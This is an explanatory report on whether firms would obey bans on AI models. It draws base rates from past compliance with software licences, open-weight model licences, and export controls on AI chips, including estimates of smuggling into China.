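# Would firms obey a ban on AI models? Evidence from past compliance with software, export, encryption and data-protection rules

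## What a ban on an AI model asks of a firm, and how compliance is counted

A ban on an AI model forbids certain people or organisations to use, buy or supply a particular artificial-intelligence system. The model is the trained program that produces the answer when someone types a question into a chatbot. In recent years governments have issued such bans on grounds of security and privacy, AI companies have refused to serve certain customers, and employers have told staff to keep particular chatbots off their work computers. A model is unsanctioned for a user if a government, the model's provider or the user's employer has forbidden them to use it. It is uncertain how many firms would give up an unsanctioned model. Bans on AI models are few and recent, so much of the evidence comes from older rules on software licences, exports, encryption and personal data.

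Forecasters need to know whether firms would obey a ban because anyone who plans to restrict AI has to assume some level of obedience, and that assumption often goes unexamined. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling study of international agreements to hold back AI development, gives results for a "compliant mutual pause" of 24 or 36 months and sets the delay in carrying it out to zero. That is a fair modelling choice, but the results depend on the obedience it assumes. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher calls the estimate speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement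 is. The range is also very wide, since if progress simply followed effort, a year's work today would take ten years at 10% and a hundred years at 1%.

Critics and supporters of a ban agree that some firms or states would cheat, but neither side has estimated the rate. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that the US government lacks the staff and technical means to check a nationwide moratorium, and would end up relying on companies and universities to certify their own compliance. On the supporters' side, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* calls for real monitoring and strict enforcement rather than reliance on goodwill.

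### Who imposes the ban, and who can break it

The word "ban" covers four quite different arrangements, and the people able to disobey are different in each.

A government can order a provider, the company that runs or sells a model, to withdraw it, and only the provider can break such an order. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch both off for everyone, a decision that applied to all its customers. Many laws on advanced AI apply to a similarly narrow group, even where they don't withdraw a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 place duties only on model developers. A bank that only uses a model therefore cannot violate them.

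A government can also apply a ban to a model's users. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and remove those they had. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order extends to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, so an agency can breach it by using a product from a supplier it never thought of as an AI company. IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted that private firms in general remain free to use DeepSeek. Firms that sell to the government may face restrictions, however. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported that one Pentagon designation effectively barred every company doing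 business with the Defense Department from using Anthropic's technology.

Rules on users can cover people other than a government's own employees. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state's executive order on DeepSeek, which covers agency employees and contract staff on state-issued devices, contractors on state-owned or leased equipment, and anyone on a state-run wireless network, which could include a visitor using a personal phone.

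A rule on what ordinary American companies may run on their own machines would be a much bigger step. In July 2026, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the government wanted such a rule, at a time when US companies were turning to Chinese models to save money. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had settled for procurement bans and technical defences and had imposed no blanket ban. How private firms would respond to one can therefore only be forecast, because there is no response to observe yet.

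AI companies also impose bans by refusing to serve customers from a given country or industry, and the state need not be involved. Customers typically break these bans by disguising who or where they are, and the usual punishment is a closed account. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names ByteDance and Ant Financial among the companies that allegedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and similar workarounds.

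The last kind of rule is an employer's policy for its own staff. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* quotes a mass email telling employees not to download, view or access anything related to DeepSeek on their government equipment. Here the employer writes and enforces the rule, and employees are the ones who can break it. Employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved is called shadow AI. It matters to governments too, because firms often use internal policies to carry out their legal duties. A contractor may therefore have a sound policy on paper and still breach its contract because a few employees ignored the policy.

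### Hosted models and open-weight models

How hard a ban is to evade depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek's models are available in both forms.

The provider of a hosted model handles every request and can decline it. Once the provider switches the model off, customers can no longer use it in breach of the ban. If the ban covers only some customers, the provider must work out who is actually using the model, and so must firms that share an account among staff or pass the model on to clients. After the June order on Claude, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to consider whether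 they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Few firms would have had a reason to record their users' nationality before.

With an open-weight model, complying with a ban is entirely up to the user. A downloaded copy keeps working after the ban, and it doesn't have to send the provider anything that would reveal the firm is using it. Every firm has to find its copies and choose to delete them. An IT department can block DeepSeek's website and app in an afternoon, but this doesn't affect a DeepSeek model the firm has already downloaded.

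Much of the writing on whether governments could enforce an AI ban concerns the training of new models, and its results do not carry over to firms that run existing ones. Training at the frontier takes enormous numbers of chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that enforcement breaks down at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), assuming nobody is actively concealing anything. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) predicts that the search for hidden computing capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit comes down, and that better algorithms will keep pushing the limit down. Running a finished model for an office takes far less computing power, perhaps a single server. Scher, discussing research experiments that need fewer than eight H100-equivalents, knows of no method that could reliably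 find all the clusters of that size in the world. A firm that quietly keeps a banned open-weight model is operating at about this scale, so catching it will take an inspection inside the firm or a report from an insider, not a search for data centres.

### Base rates and reference classes

A forecaster who wants to know whether firms would delete a banned model is usually safer starting with how similar cases turned out than with the details of the ban, such as how severe the penalties are or what the firms' lawyers would advise. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, and that set is called the reference class.

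Suppose inspectors enforcing an older rule visited 200 firms and found 30 in breach, a base rate of 15%. If 50 of the 200 were defence contractors, and only two of those were in breach, the rate is 4% for defence contractors and almost 19% for the other 150 firms. A forecaster considering a ban that applies to Pentagon suppliers would lean towards the 4%, but cautiously, because it is based on only two breaches.

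The choice of reference class is a judgement about which similarities matter, since the older rules resemble AI bans in different respects. Unlicensed software is like a banned open-weight model because the copy keeps working even when using it is illegal. Export controls on chips resemble a provider's refusal to serve some customers, since the seller has to find out who the buyer really is. Banks that forbade their traders to use private messaging apps were in a similar position to an employer that forbids a chatbot. Data-protection law is closer to the long rules that governments write for contractors, which impose so many duties that a firm can comply with most of them and still be in breach.

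### One set of facts, five rates

A noncompliance rate is the share of firms, installations or goods that break a rule, or the share of duties that go unmet. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted, and news reports often leave that out.

In an invented example, a government bans an open-weight model that 100 firms use. The ban requires each firm to obtain no new copies, delete its existing ones, certify that its own machines no longer hold the model, and check whether its suppliers' products contain it. Before the ban, the 100 firms ran the model on 2,000 machines, which together handled a million requests a day. After the ban, 95 firms delete the model. The other five, all heavy users, keep running it on 240 machines that handle 400,000 requests a day, and falsely certify that they have deleted it. Of the 95 firms that deleted their copies, 60 never check their suppliers'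 products.

| Unit of the count | In breach | Noncompliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms still using the model | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Machines still running it | 240 of 2,000 | 12% |
| Legal duties | 70 of 400 | 17.5% |
| Requests, compared with the volume before the ban | 400,000 of 1,000,000 | 40% |
| Firms in breach of at least one duty | 65 of 100 | 65% |

One newspaper could report that 95% of firms had given up the model and another that two-thirds of firms were breaking the law, and both would be correct. The count by duty matters in practice because US federal contractors already work under a clause that imposes several duties. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor may not supply a prohibited product or use one in performing the contract, and must keep checking a government website for new prohibitions. A firm that has never supplied or used a banned product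 can still breach the clause by failing to check the website.

The right way to count compliance depends on the ban's purpose. If the purpose is to keep sensitive data away from a foreign provider, the volume of use matters most, and the ban in the invented case has achieved little more than half of its purpose. If a single violator could do irreparable harm, even the 5% figure makes the risk look smaller than it is. If each of 100 firms had an independent 5% chance of disobeying, the chance that at least one would disobey would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

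Scher's estimate measures the total volume of research. Research effort at 1–10% of its old level could mean that thousands of people dabble or that one well-funded laboratory carries on as before, which are very different outcomes. The likely violators in the plan are secret state projects, established companies that are "generally law-abiding", and rogue academics with few resources. Past compliance by ordinary firms is decent evidence about the companies but poor evidence about a secret state project.

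Calculating a compliance rate also requires knowing how many organizations the ban covers. The Brookings article says there would be no easy way even to list the companies and universities subject to a moratorium. Without that list, nobody can say what share of them obeyed, and researchers rely on the firms they happen to know about, such as those that answered a survey or attracted an inspection. The count of violations is incomplete too, because it can include only those that somebody noticed.

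### Four ways to be out of compliance

Firms may have a banned model on their servers for different reasons. Some have read and understood the rule and decided to carry on. This is deliberate violation, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether firms would obey. Such a firm presumably weighs the model's value against the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone able to punish the violation notices it, multiplied by the loss the firm would suffer if caught.

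The other firm doesn't know it is using the model, perhaps because it bought a customer-service tool whose maker had built it on DeepSeek. Whether the firm was negligent depends on how hard it looked. When US intelligence agencies excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from their supply chain, in an order that also bound their contractors, National Law Review advised those contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they sold or used its products. A firm that makes no inquiry is negligent, while one that asks its suppliers and gets a wrong answer is less at fault. An inspector checking each machine would record both firms the same way.

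In a third sort of firm, the rule is clear but staff ignore it. Managers know, or could find out by asking, and allow it because the work gets done faster. Nobody at the top has decided to break the law. This toleration is hard to count because a survey of employees will find the use but a survey of compliance officers at the same company may well miss it, even if both groups answer honestly.

Finally, firms can disagree in good faith with the authorities about what the rule requires. According to National Law Review, the clause that binds federal contractors leaves them "to speculate what constitutes prohibited 'use'". For example, a contractor might use a banned backup program for its payroll but not for its government work. The clause covers use in performing the contract, and a careful lawyer could argue either way about whether payroll counts. Whether the firm was recorded as compliant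 would depend on who was counting. The DeepSeek order raises a similar problem, because it tells agencies to remove the products immediately "or seek an Exception", and allows 60 days for the request. An agency could therefore keep running DeepSeek for some weeks and still be following the order.

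## How often software is used without a valid licence

A software licence is permission to run a program on certain terms, usually for a price and on a fixed number of computers. An unlicensed copy runs as well as a licensed one, so the history of software licensing shows how people behave when an illegal copy is easy to keep.

Most of the figures come from BSA, a trade association of software companies. Since 2003 it has worked with IDC, a market research firm, to estimate how much of the software on personal computers is unlicensed. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) puts the global rate at 43% of installations in 2013, 39% in 2015 and 37% in 2017. The 2017 figure, now nine years old, seems to be the latest, since BSA's *Methodology*, on its website, still gives 2017 as the survey year.

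The global rate is an average of very different national rates. In 2017, 15% of installations in the United States were unlicensed, the lowest rate of any country BSA lists. The rate was 20% in Germany, 32% in France, 56% in India, 66% in China and 90% in Libya. A low rate can still mean a lot of unlicensed software, which BSA valued at $8.6 billion in the United States and $6.8 billion in China.

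The average can also move when nobody's behaviour has changed. Between 2011 and 2013 the rate for Asia and the Pacific rose from 60% to 62%, even though rates fell in China, India, Japan and most of the region's other countries. This probably happened because computer sales grew fastest where piracy was most common. For a forecast about a particular firm, the rate in its country is a better starting point than the 37%.

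BSA has published little about particular industries, but BSA (2016) put the worldwide rate of unlicensed software in banking, insurance and securities at 25% in 2015. That is surprisingly high, given that financial firms employ people whose whole job is to make sure colleagues follow rules. The rate for all software that year was much higher, at 39%, but compliance departments don't explain the whole gap, because the 39% includes home computers. The financial industry may also be concentrated in countries where piracy is rarer.

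### How IDC calculates the rate

IDC cannot count unlicensed copies directly, so it estimates how much software people installed in a year and how much they acquired legally, and treats the difference as unlicensed. The calculation for one country has three steps.

1. Multiply the number of PCs that received software during the year by the average number of programs added to each. This gives the total units installed. The average comes from surveys, and for the 2017 figures IDC questioned more than 22,500 users in 32 countries.
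2. Divide the country's software sales by the average price of a unit. This gives the number of legal units. The average price takes in shop prices, bulk discounts, preinstalled copies and free programs.
3. Subtract the legal units from the total, and divide what remains by the total.

As a formula:

unlicensed rate = 1 − (sales ÷ average price) ÷ (PCs × programs per PC)

Suppose people in a country installed 100 million units of software in a year and spent $6.3 billion on it. If the average price was $100, they bought 63 million units, and 37% of installations were unlicensed. If the average price was $90, they bought 70 million units, and the rate was 30%. The estimate is equally sensitive to the number of installations. If the average price was $100 but people installed only 90 million units, the rate is again 30%.

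The same mistake matters far more in a country where piracy is rare. If the rate is 15%, lowering the average price by a tenth raises the legal share from 85% to 94%, which leaves less than 6% unlicensed. If the rate is 90%, the same correction only lowers it to 89%. BSA's figure for Libya is therefore fairly robust, but a modest error about prices could make its figure for the United States more than twice the true one. Since 2011, IDC's analysts in 25 countries have supplied extra price information as a check, but the 2018 report gives its rates without margins of error.

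The count is hard to apply to AI models because it leaves out servers, where a firm would probably run a large open-weight model, and covers only software installed during the year. A firm that stopped copying programs in 2010 but was still running its old copies in 2017 would add nothing to the 2017 rate. A firm that quietly kept a banned model would be doing much the same thing.

### Criticism of the figures, and BSA's replies

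BSA has an interest in a high number, because its members sell the software and it presses governments for stronger enforcement. The Economist's *Software theft is bad so is misstating* (2005) said that critics had already accused the group of inflating its figures for political ends. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Smoke and mirrors?* (2005) reported the magazine's objections to the method: the samples might be unrepresentative, IDC was assuming how much software the average PC held, and the data for some countries were guesses. In a letter that appears in brainwagon's *BSA disgusted with critiques of their inflammatory piracy loss methodology* (2005), BSA's Beth Scott called the accusation of deliberate inflation "ridiculous" and said that the problem "is real and needs no exaggeration".

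BSA reported that Canada's software piracy rate fell from 33% to 32% in 2008, but *BSA Admits Canadian Software Piracy Rates Estimated* (Geist, 2009) reported that IDC had surveyed nobody in Canada for that edition. BSA replied that the number of programs per PC is stable in mature markets, so IDC concentrates its surveys on more volatile ones and relies on sales and shipment data elsewhere. In a comment under the article, Dale Curtis of BSA added that the method was "a model, not a scientific measurement". This is a reasonable defence of the rough level of the Canadian rate, but it gives little support to the one-point fall, which is smaller than almost any error the model could contain.

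Changes of method also make it harder to identify a trend in the series. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* (Png, 2010) examines BSA's change of consultant and method around 2002–03. The average fall in piracy rates slowed afterwards from 2.0 percentage points a year to 1.1. In an earlier version of the paper, Png estimated that the switch had inflated rates by almost four points on average, about twice the fall that BSA reported between 2015 and 2017.

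Some of the fiercest criticism of BSA's piracy figures concerns the estimated losses, not the rate of unlicensed use. Techdirt's *Research Director Of BSA Study Admits BSA Is Misleading The Public* reported that the research director thought only about 10% of copied software represented a lost sale. The researchers had called their total the "retail value" of pirated software, but BSA had promoted it as "sales lost to piracy". This is a serious objection to BSA's headline figures of billions of dollars, but it doesn't affect the share of installations that are unlicensed, because a firm that runs an unlicensed copy breaks the licence even if it would never have paid for the program.

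### What Microsoft's own data showed

Examining actual machines is a better test of BSA's rates. The economists Athey and Stern (2015), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, did this for Windows 7 while working as consulting researchers at Microsoft. Computers enrolled in automatic updates regularly sent Microsoft their product key, the code that unlocks Windows, along with details such as the manufacturer. Athey and Stern sampled 10 million machines from 2011 and 2012. They classed a machine as pirated only if it unambiguously failed every check, for example by using a key that belonged to Dell on a computer Dell had not made.

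Just over 25% of the machines failed. The country rates can be compared with BSA's for 2011, although BSA counted all PC software, not only Windows.

| Country | BSA, all PC software, 2011 | Athey and Stern, Windows 7, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 21% | under 3% |
| Israel | 31% | 30–40% |
| South Korea | 40% | 30–40% |
| Brazil | 53% | nearly 60% |
| Russia | 63% | nearly 60% |
| China | 77% | nearly 60% |

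Both methods find a lot of piracy in broadly the same countries, which is good evidence that BSA is measuring something real. Their estimates differ most, in proportion, for Japan. Windows usually comes preinstalled, so it should be pirated less than other programs, but a small error in IDC's prices would also produce a large proportional gap in a country with little piracy.

Athey and Stern regard their estimate of the piracy rate as a lower bound, because people with pirated copies may avoid automatic updates. They also left out organisations that buy Windows in bulk under a contract with Microsoft. These include most of the large employers whose response to an AI ban would matter to a forecaster.

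Poor countries have more piracy, but income per person no longer predicted the piracy rate once Athey and Stern controlled for the quality of a country's legal institutions, its broadband and its record of innovation. Moscow and Sydney had nearly the same income per person, yet the piracy rate was 56% in Moscow and 15% in Sydney. These correlations across 95 countries don't prove that courts cause compliance, but they suggest that a forecaster choosing a reference class should match firms by their country's legal system before its income per person.

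The choice of edition is also evidence that the piracy was deliberate rather than careless. More than 70% of the pirated copies were of Windows Ultimate, the most advanced edition, and nearly 70% of all the Ultimate copies in the sample were pirated. People who had merely lost track of their licences would have ended up with the ordinary edition that most people bought.

### Businesses and home users

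BSA's country tables combine businesses and households, although IDC calculates their sales separately. An older BSA series covered only business applications. Pinsent Masons' *37% of business software is pirated* reports that series' rates for 2000 as 37% worldwide, 34% in Western Europe and 94% in China. The 2017 figure is also 37%, but this is a coincidence, because it includes home software and comes from a different method.

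Surveys give little reason to think that businesses are more scrupulous than households. BSA (2012) reported that business decision-makers admitted to pirating software more often than other users did. Route Fifty's *Surprise* (2012) reported that, among frequent pirates, these decision-makers were more than twice as likely as other users to say they bought a program for one computer and then installed it on others in the office. Respondents may not have been candid, but they had little reason to confess to piracy they hadn't committed.

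It is harder to say how much of this is deliberate. *Partner Piracy Impact Study*, an IDC report by Bibby, Gantz and White, defines piracy to include installing a program on more machines than a bulk licence allows, and notes that it may be inadvertent. A reader's comment under Geist's *Business Software Alliance on Canadian Piracy Rates* (2009) gives the example of a company that had installed a program on the computers of staff who never used it, so it had too many copies but apparently no more users than it had paid for. An IDC count does not distinguish that company from one that downloaded a stolen key.

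Managers often don't know what their staff have installed. In BSA's 2015 survey, chief information officers guessed that 15% of employees loaded software onto the company network without their knowledge, but 26% of employees said they did. This is not a piracy rate, since some of that software was presumably free and legal, but it shows that managers who answer honestly can miss almost half of the employees who are breaking a company rule. Written policies don't solve this problem by themselves. In the 2017 survey, 54% of chief information officers said they had a formal policy on licensed software, but only 35% of workers knew of one.

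None of these sources gives a rate for large firms in rich countries. The closest figures, 25% for finance and 15% for the United States, are only rough guides for a forecaster. Both are shares of installations, so the share of firms in breach could be much lower or much higher.

### Audits, online activation and subscriptions

Software companies have tried three main ways of making customers pay. The oldest is the licence audit, in which the vendor uses a contractual right to check how many copies a customer is running. BSA also pursues firms on its members' behalf and offers rewards for reporting piracy. It credits "years of education and enforcement" with part of the modest fall in unlicensed software. IDC attributes about 60% of the drop between 2015 and 2017 to better compliance, and some of the rest to falling PC sales. By that estimate, better compliance lowered the rate by little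 more than one percentage point over two years. Neither organisation isolates the effect of audits.

Customers' survey answers suggest that audits have a weak effect. When BSA asked chief information officers in 2017 about the main benefits of complying with licences, 54% named lower security risks, 43% less risk of legal trouble and 19% less disruption from audits. In BSA's earlier survey, only about one in five frequent pirates in mature markets, and 15% in emerging ones, regarded the risk of getting caught as a reason not to pirate. The earlier survey understates deterrence, because a question put to frequent pirates leaves out anyone whom the risk had fully deterred.

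Customers who fail an audit can usually resolve the problem by paying. One Microsoft reseller told Bibby and colleagues that on finding pirated software "we cease work until the client purchases the appropriate licenses". A firm caught with a banned AI model would have to give it up rather than pay for it, which makes the firm more likely to hide the model and less likely to invite anyone in to check. Software piracy is therefore probably too optimistic a guide, in this respect, to how firms would react to a ban.

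Online activation, in which a program contacts its maker to have its product key checked, was supposed to make audits less necessary. Windows 7 shows how this can fail even when the maker detects the violation. About three months before the launch, Microsoft sent keys to computer manufacturers so that they could start preinstalling the system. Within days Lenovo's key was on the internet. Microsoft gave Lenovo a new key, and users of the leaked one got a black desktop background and a warning every thirty minutes, but websites soon explained how to turn both off.

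Microsoft nevertheless let these users activate Windows and continued to send them updates, arguing that this protected them from malicious software. Athey and Stern found that twelve keys accounted for more than 90% of the piracy they observed, but they doubted that cancelling those keys would have achieved much, since pirates would have moved on to others. Microsoft may also have had a commercial reason not to punish violations it could see. According to The Economist, Bill Gates remarked in the 1990s that piracy in China was useful to Microsoft, because the company would eventually find a way to make money from users who had come to depend on its products.

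Governments had no more success when they tried to cut off the supply of pirated software. During 2011 and 2012, several countries blocked the Pirate Bay, then the largest source of pirated files, but Athey and Stern found no effect on Windows piracy. People could get the same files elsewhere. If a government ordered one download site to remove an open-weight model, people could probably still get it from another.

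Subscriptions to software that runs on the vendor's computers make a bigger difference, because the vendor can close an account whose owner stops paying, much as Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms of service. IDC estimated that cloud services delivered 22% of the world's software functionality by 2017. BSA never estimated how much of the fall in piracy since 2013 was due to these services. Its count includes cloud services that replace PC programs, so a firm that swapped a pirated office suite for a subscription would bring the rate down even if its attitude to licences had not changed. If five employees share one paid login, however, there is no extra installation for IDC to count.

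### Licences on AI models

Open-weight models come with licences too, and researchers have begun to check whether developers follow them. Most of these models are free, so a developer who breaks the licence usually saves no money. The licence typically requires anyone who reuses the model to credit its makers or pass on certain restrictions to the next user.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, into applications on GitHub, where programmers publish code. They parsed the code to confirm that each application loaded the model rather than just mentioning it, then compared the two licences. The application's licence conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%), a problem they call licence drift. Typically, the model's licence forbids certain uses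 and requires developers to pass on the prohibition, but the application's developer publishes the application under a standard licence that permits almost anything.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which rules are used to identify violations. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules from an earlier academic study, the rate was 1.1%, and with the European Commission's rules it was 3.2%. They argue that these older rules miss conditions peculiar to AI licences, which is plausible because 84.9% of the violations they found involved such a licence. It is less clear whether a court would enforce all those conditions, and some legal scholars consider many of the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use fragile.

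Most of the drift looks like carelessness. Developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their own application, without giving up the model or paying anyone. The violations most likely to have been made for gain are those in which an application used a model licensed for non-commercial use but was released under a licence allowing commercial use. These made up 7.0% of the violations, or about 2.5% of all the links. Even these applications may not have made money, since some could be students' hobby projects.

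Permissive licences allow nearly any use, but anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and a copyright notice. A follow-up audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether works with a permissive label contained both. It found both in 74.2% of 16,408 GitHub applications and 3.2% of 4,077 Hugging Face models.

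A company that leaves the licence text out of its own model is not infringing its own copyright, so the 97% figure does not mean that 97% of the people who publish models are breaking the law. The company gains nothing from the omission, which makes it difficult for others to reuse the model properly. The 15 most-followed organisations in the sample, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, met both requirements for only 7 of 462 models and datasets, even though these companies have large legal departments. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the websites is responsible. On GitHub it is standard practice to add a licence file, while Hugging Face lets publishers state the licence as a label on the model's description page. If they are right, a small change to an upload form could improve compliance more than the threat of lawsuits.

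Developers handled other people's licensing documentation much worse than their own. Jewitt and colleagues examined 2,104 cases in which an application used a model with complete documentation. The application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them (5.75%), although the notice was available and copying it took almost no effort. This result is discouraging for any ban that requires firms to check what their suppliers' products contain.

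These audits count software projects, many of which are not run by firms, and they infer behaviour from labels and files. The same limitations apply to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which tracked licences across families of models on Hugging Face. When developers adapt an existing model and change its licence, they tend to replace restrictive commercial licences, such as those on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, with permissive ones. The paper infers that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, but the same pattern could arise if developers simply picked the most familiar licence.

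The licence terms most like a ban are those that forbid particular uses of a model, such as surveillance. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), 12.1% of models on Hugging Face carry such a licence, and the tools to track whether users obey it are lacking. A forbidden use on a private computer is harder to detect than a missing copyright notice, which anyone who downloads the files can see.

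## How well export controls on AI chips have held

Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of banned AI chips into China, although most firms may well obey the rules on chips better than they obey software licences. One would expect better compliance because a chip is much harder to copy than a program. It has to be made in a specialised factory, and a smuggler must get physical servers across a border. The punishment is also heavier than for unlicensed software. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for breaking the US export law.

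### What the controls forbid

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule still applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that legally buys an Nvidia server breaks US law if it ships the server to China without a licence. This practice is known as diversion.

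The 2022 rule limited how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with two chips for the Chinese market that calculated about as fast as the banned ones but exchanged data more slowly. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought almost 240,000 of them before BIS restricted those too, in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated about 15% as fast as its best chip at the time, and sold roughly 1.5 million in China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

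None of these sales violated the rules. Nvidia read each rule closely and sold whatever was still allowed, as one should expect of a company with good lawyers and a valuable market. If a government banned AI models above a certain test score, it could expect some providers to release models that scored just below the limit.

The US has since loosened the rules and then tightened them again. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025 and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 that December. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by the following November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the later tightening, in which BIS required new licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and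 Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, and for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. A count of violations from 2022 to 2026 therefore includes breaches of several different rules.

### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median number of actual chips is lower, at 466,000, because newer chips count as more than one H100 each.

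The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from twelve cases in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged that chips were diverted from legal trade. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

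The other calculation multiplies the number of vendors selling banned chips inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI relied mainly on press investigations, which suggested there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024. It assumed each vendor sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through these vendors, and scaled up the total to include chips that buyers obtained without them. The median estimate was about 700,000.

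The two medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both calculations use some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips. The ranges are also so wide that the two results could hardly have contradicted each other. The combined figure is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion figure more weight, because averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

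### The assumed detection rate

The estimate of chip diversion depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%. Its 90% range is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

No direct evidence exists for this detection rate, because nobody knows how much smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimates of how often tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) are detected. It assumed a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That reasoning is sensible, but it applies only to smugglers who are eventually caught.

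A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on the choice. It assumes that 150,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged to have reached China actually did, which is roughly the number left after applying discounts of the size Epoch AI uses.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

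Every row uses the same evidence, yet the highest total is eight times the lowest. The rate is also a share of volume, so it could be badly wrong if investigators missed just one or two very large schemes.

### Other estimates, and the trade statistics

An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. The two estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

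CNAS modelled two routes for chips into China. In one, shell companies bought small lots from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies bought large lots directly and sent some of the chips on. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

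ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also builds on the one from CNAS. Its median for 2025 alone rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news of a single indictment in a large case involving staff of the server maker Supermicro.

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates without requiring a guess about the detection rate. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. Some of the gap is probably due to ordinary servers or differences in record-keeping, but its size makes the lowest smuggling estimates hard to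 believe.

Customs officers have intercepted very little by comparison. Malaysia seized 72 server units in June 2026, worth S$16.7 million according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). A second seizure, reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), was worth about 0.4% of the gap Juniewicz found.

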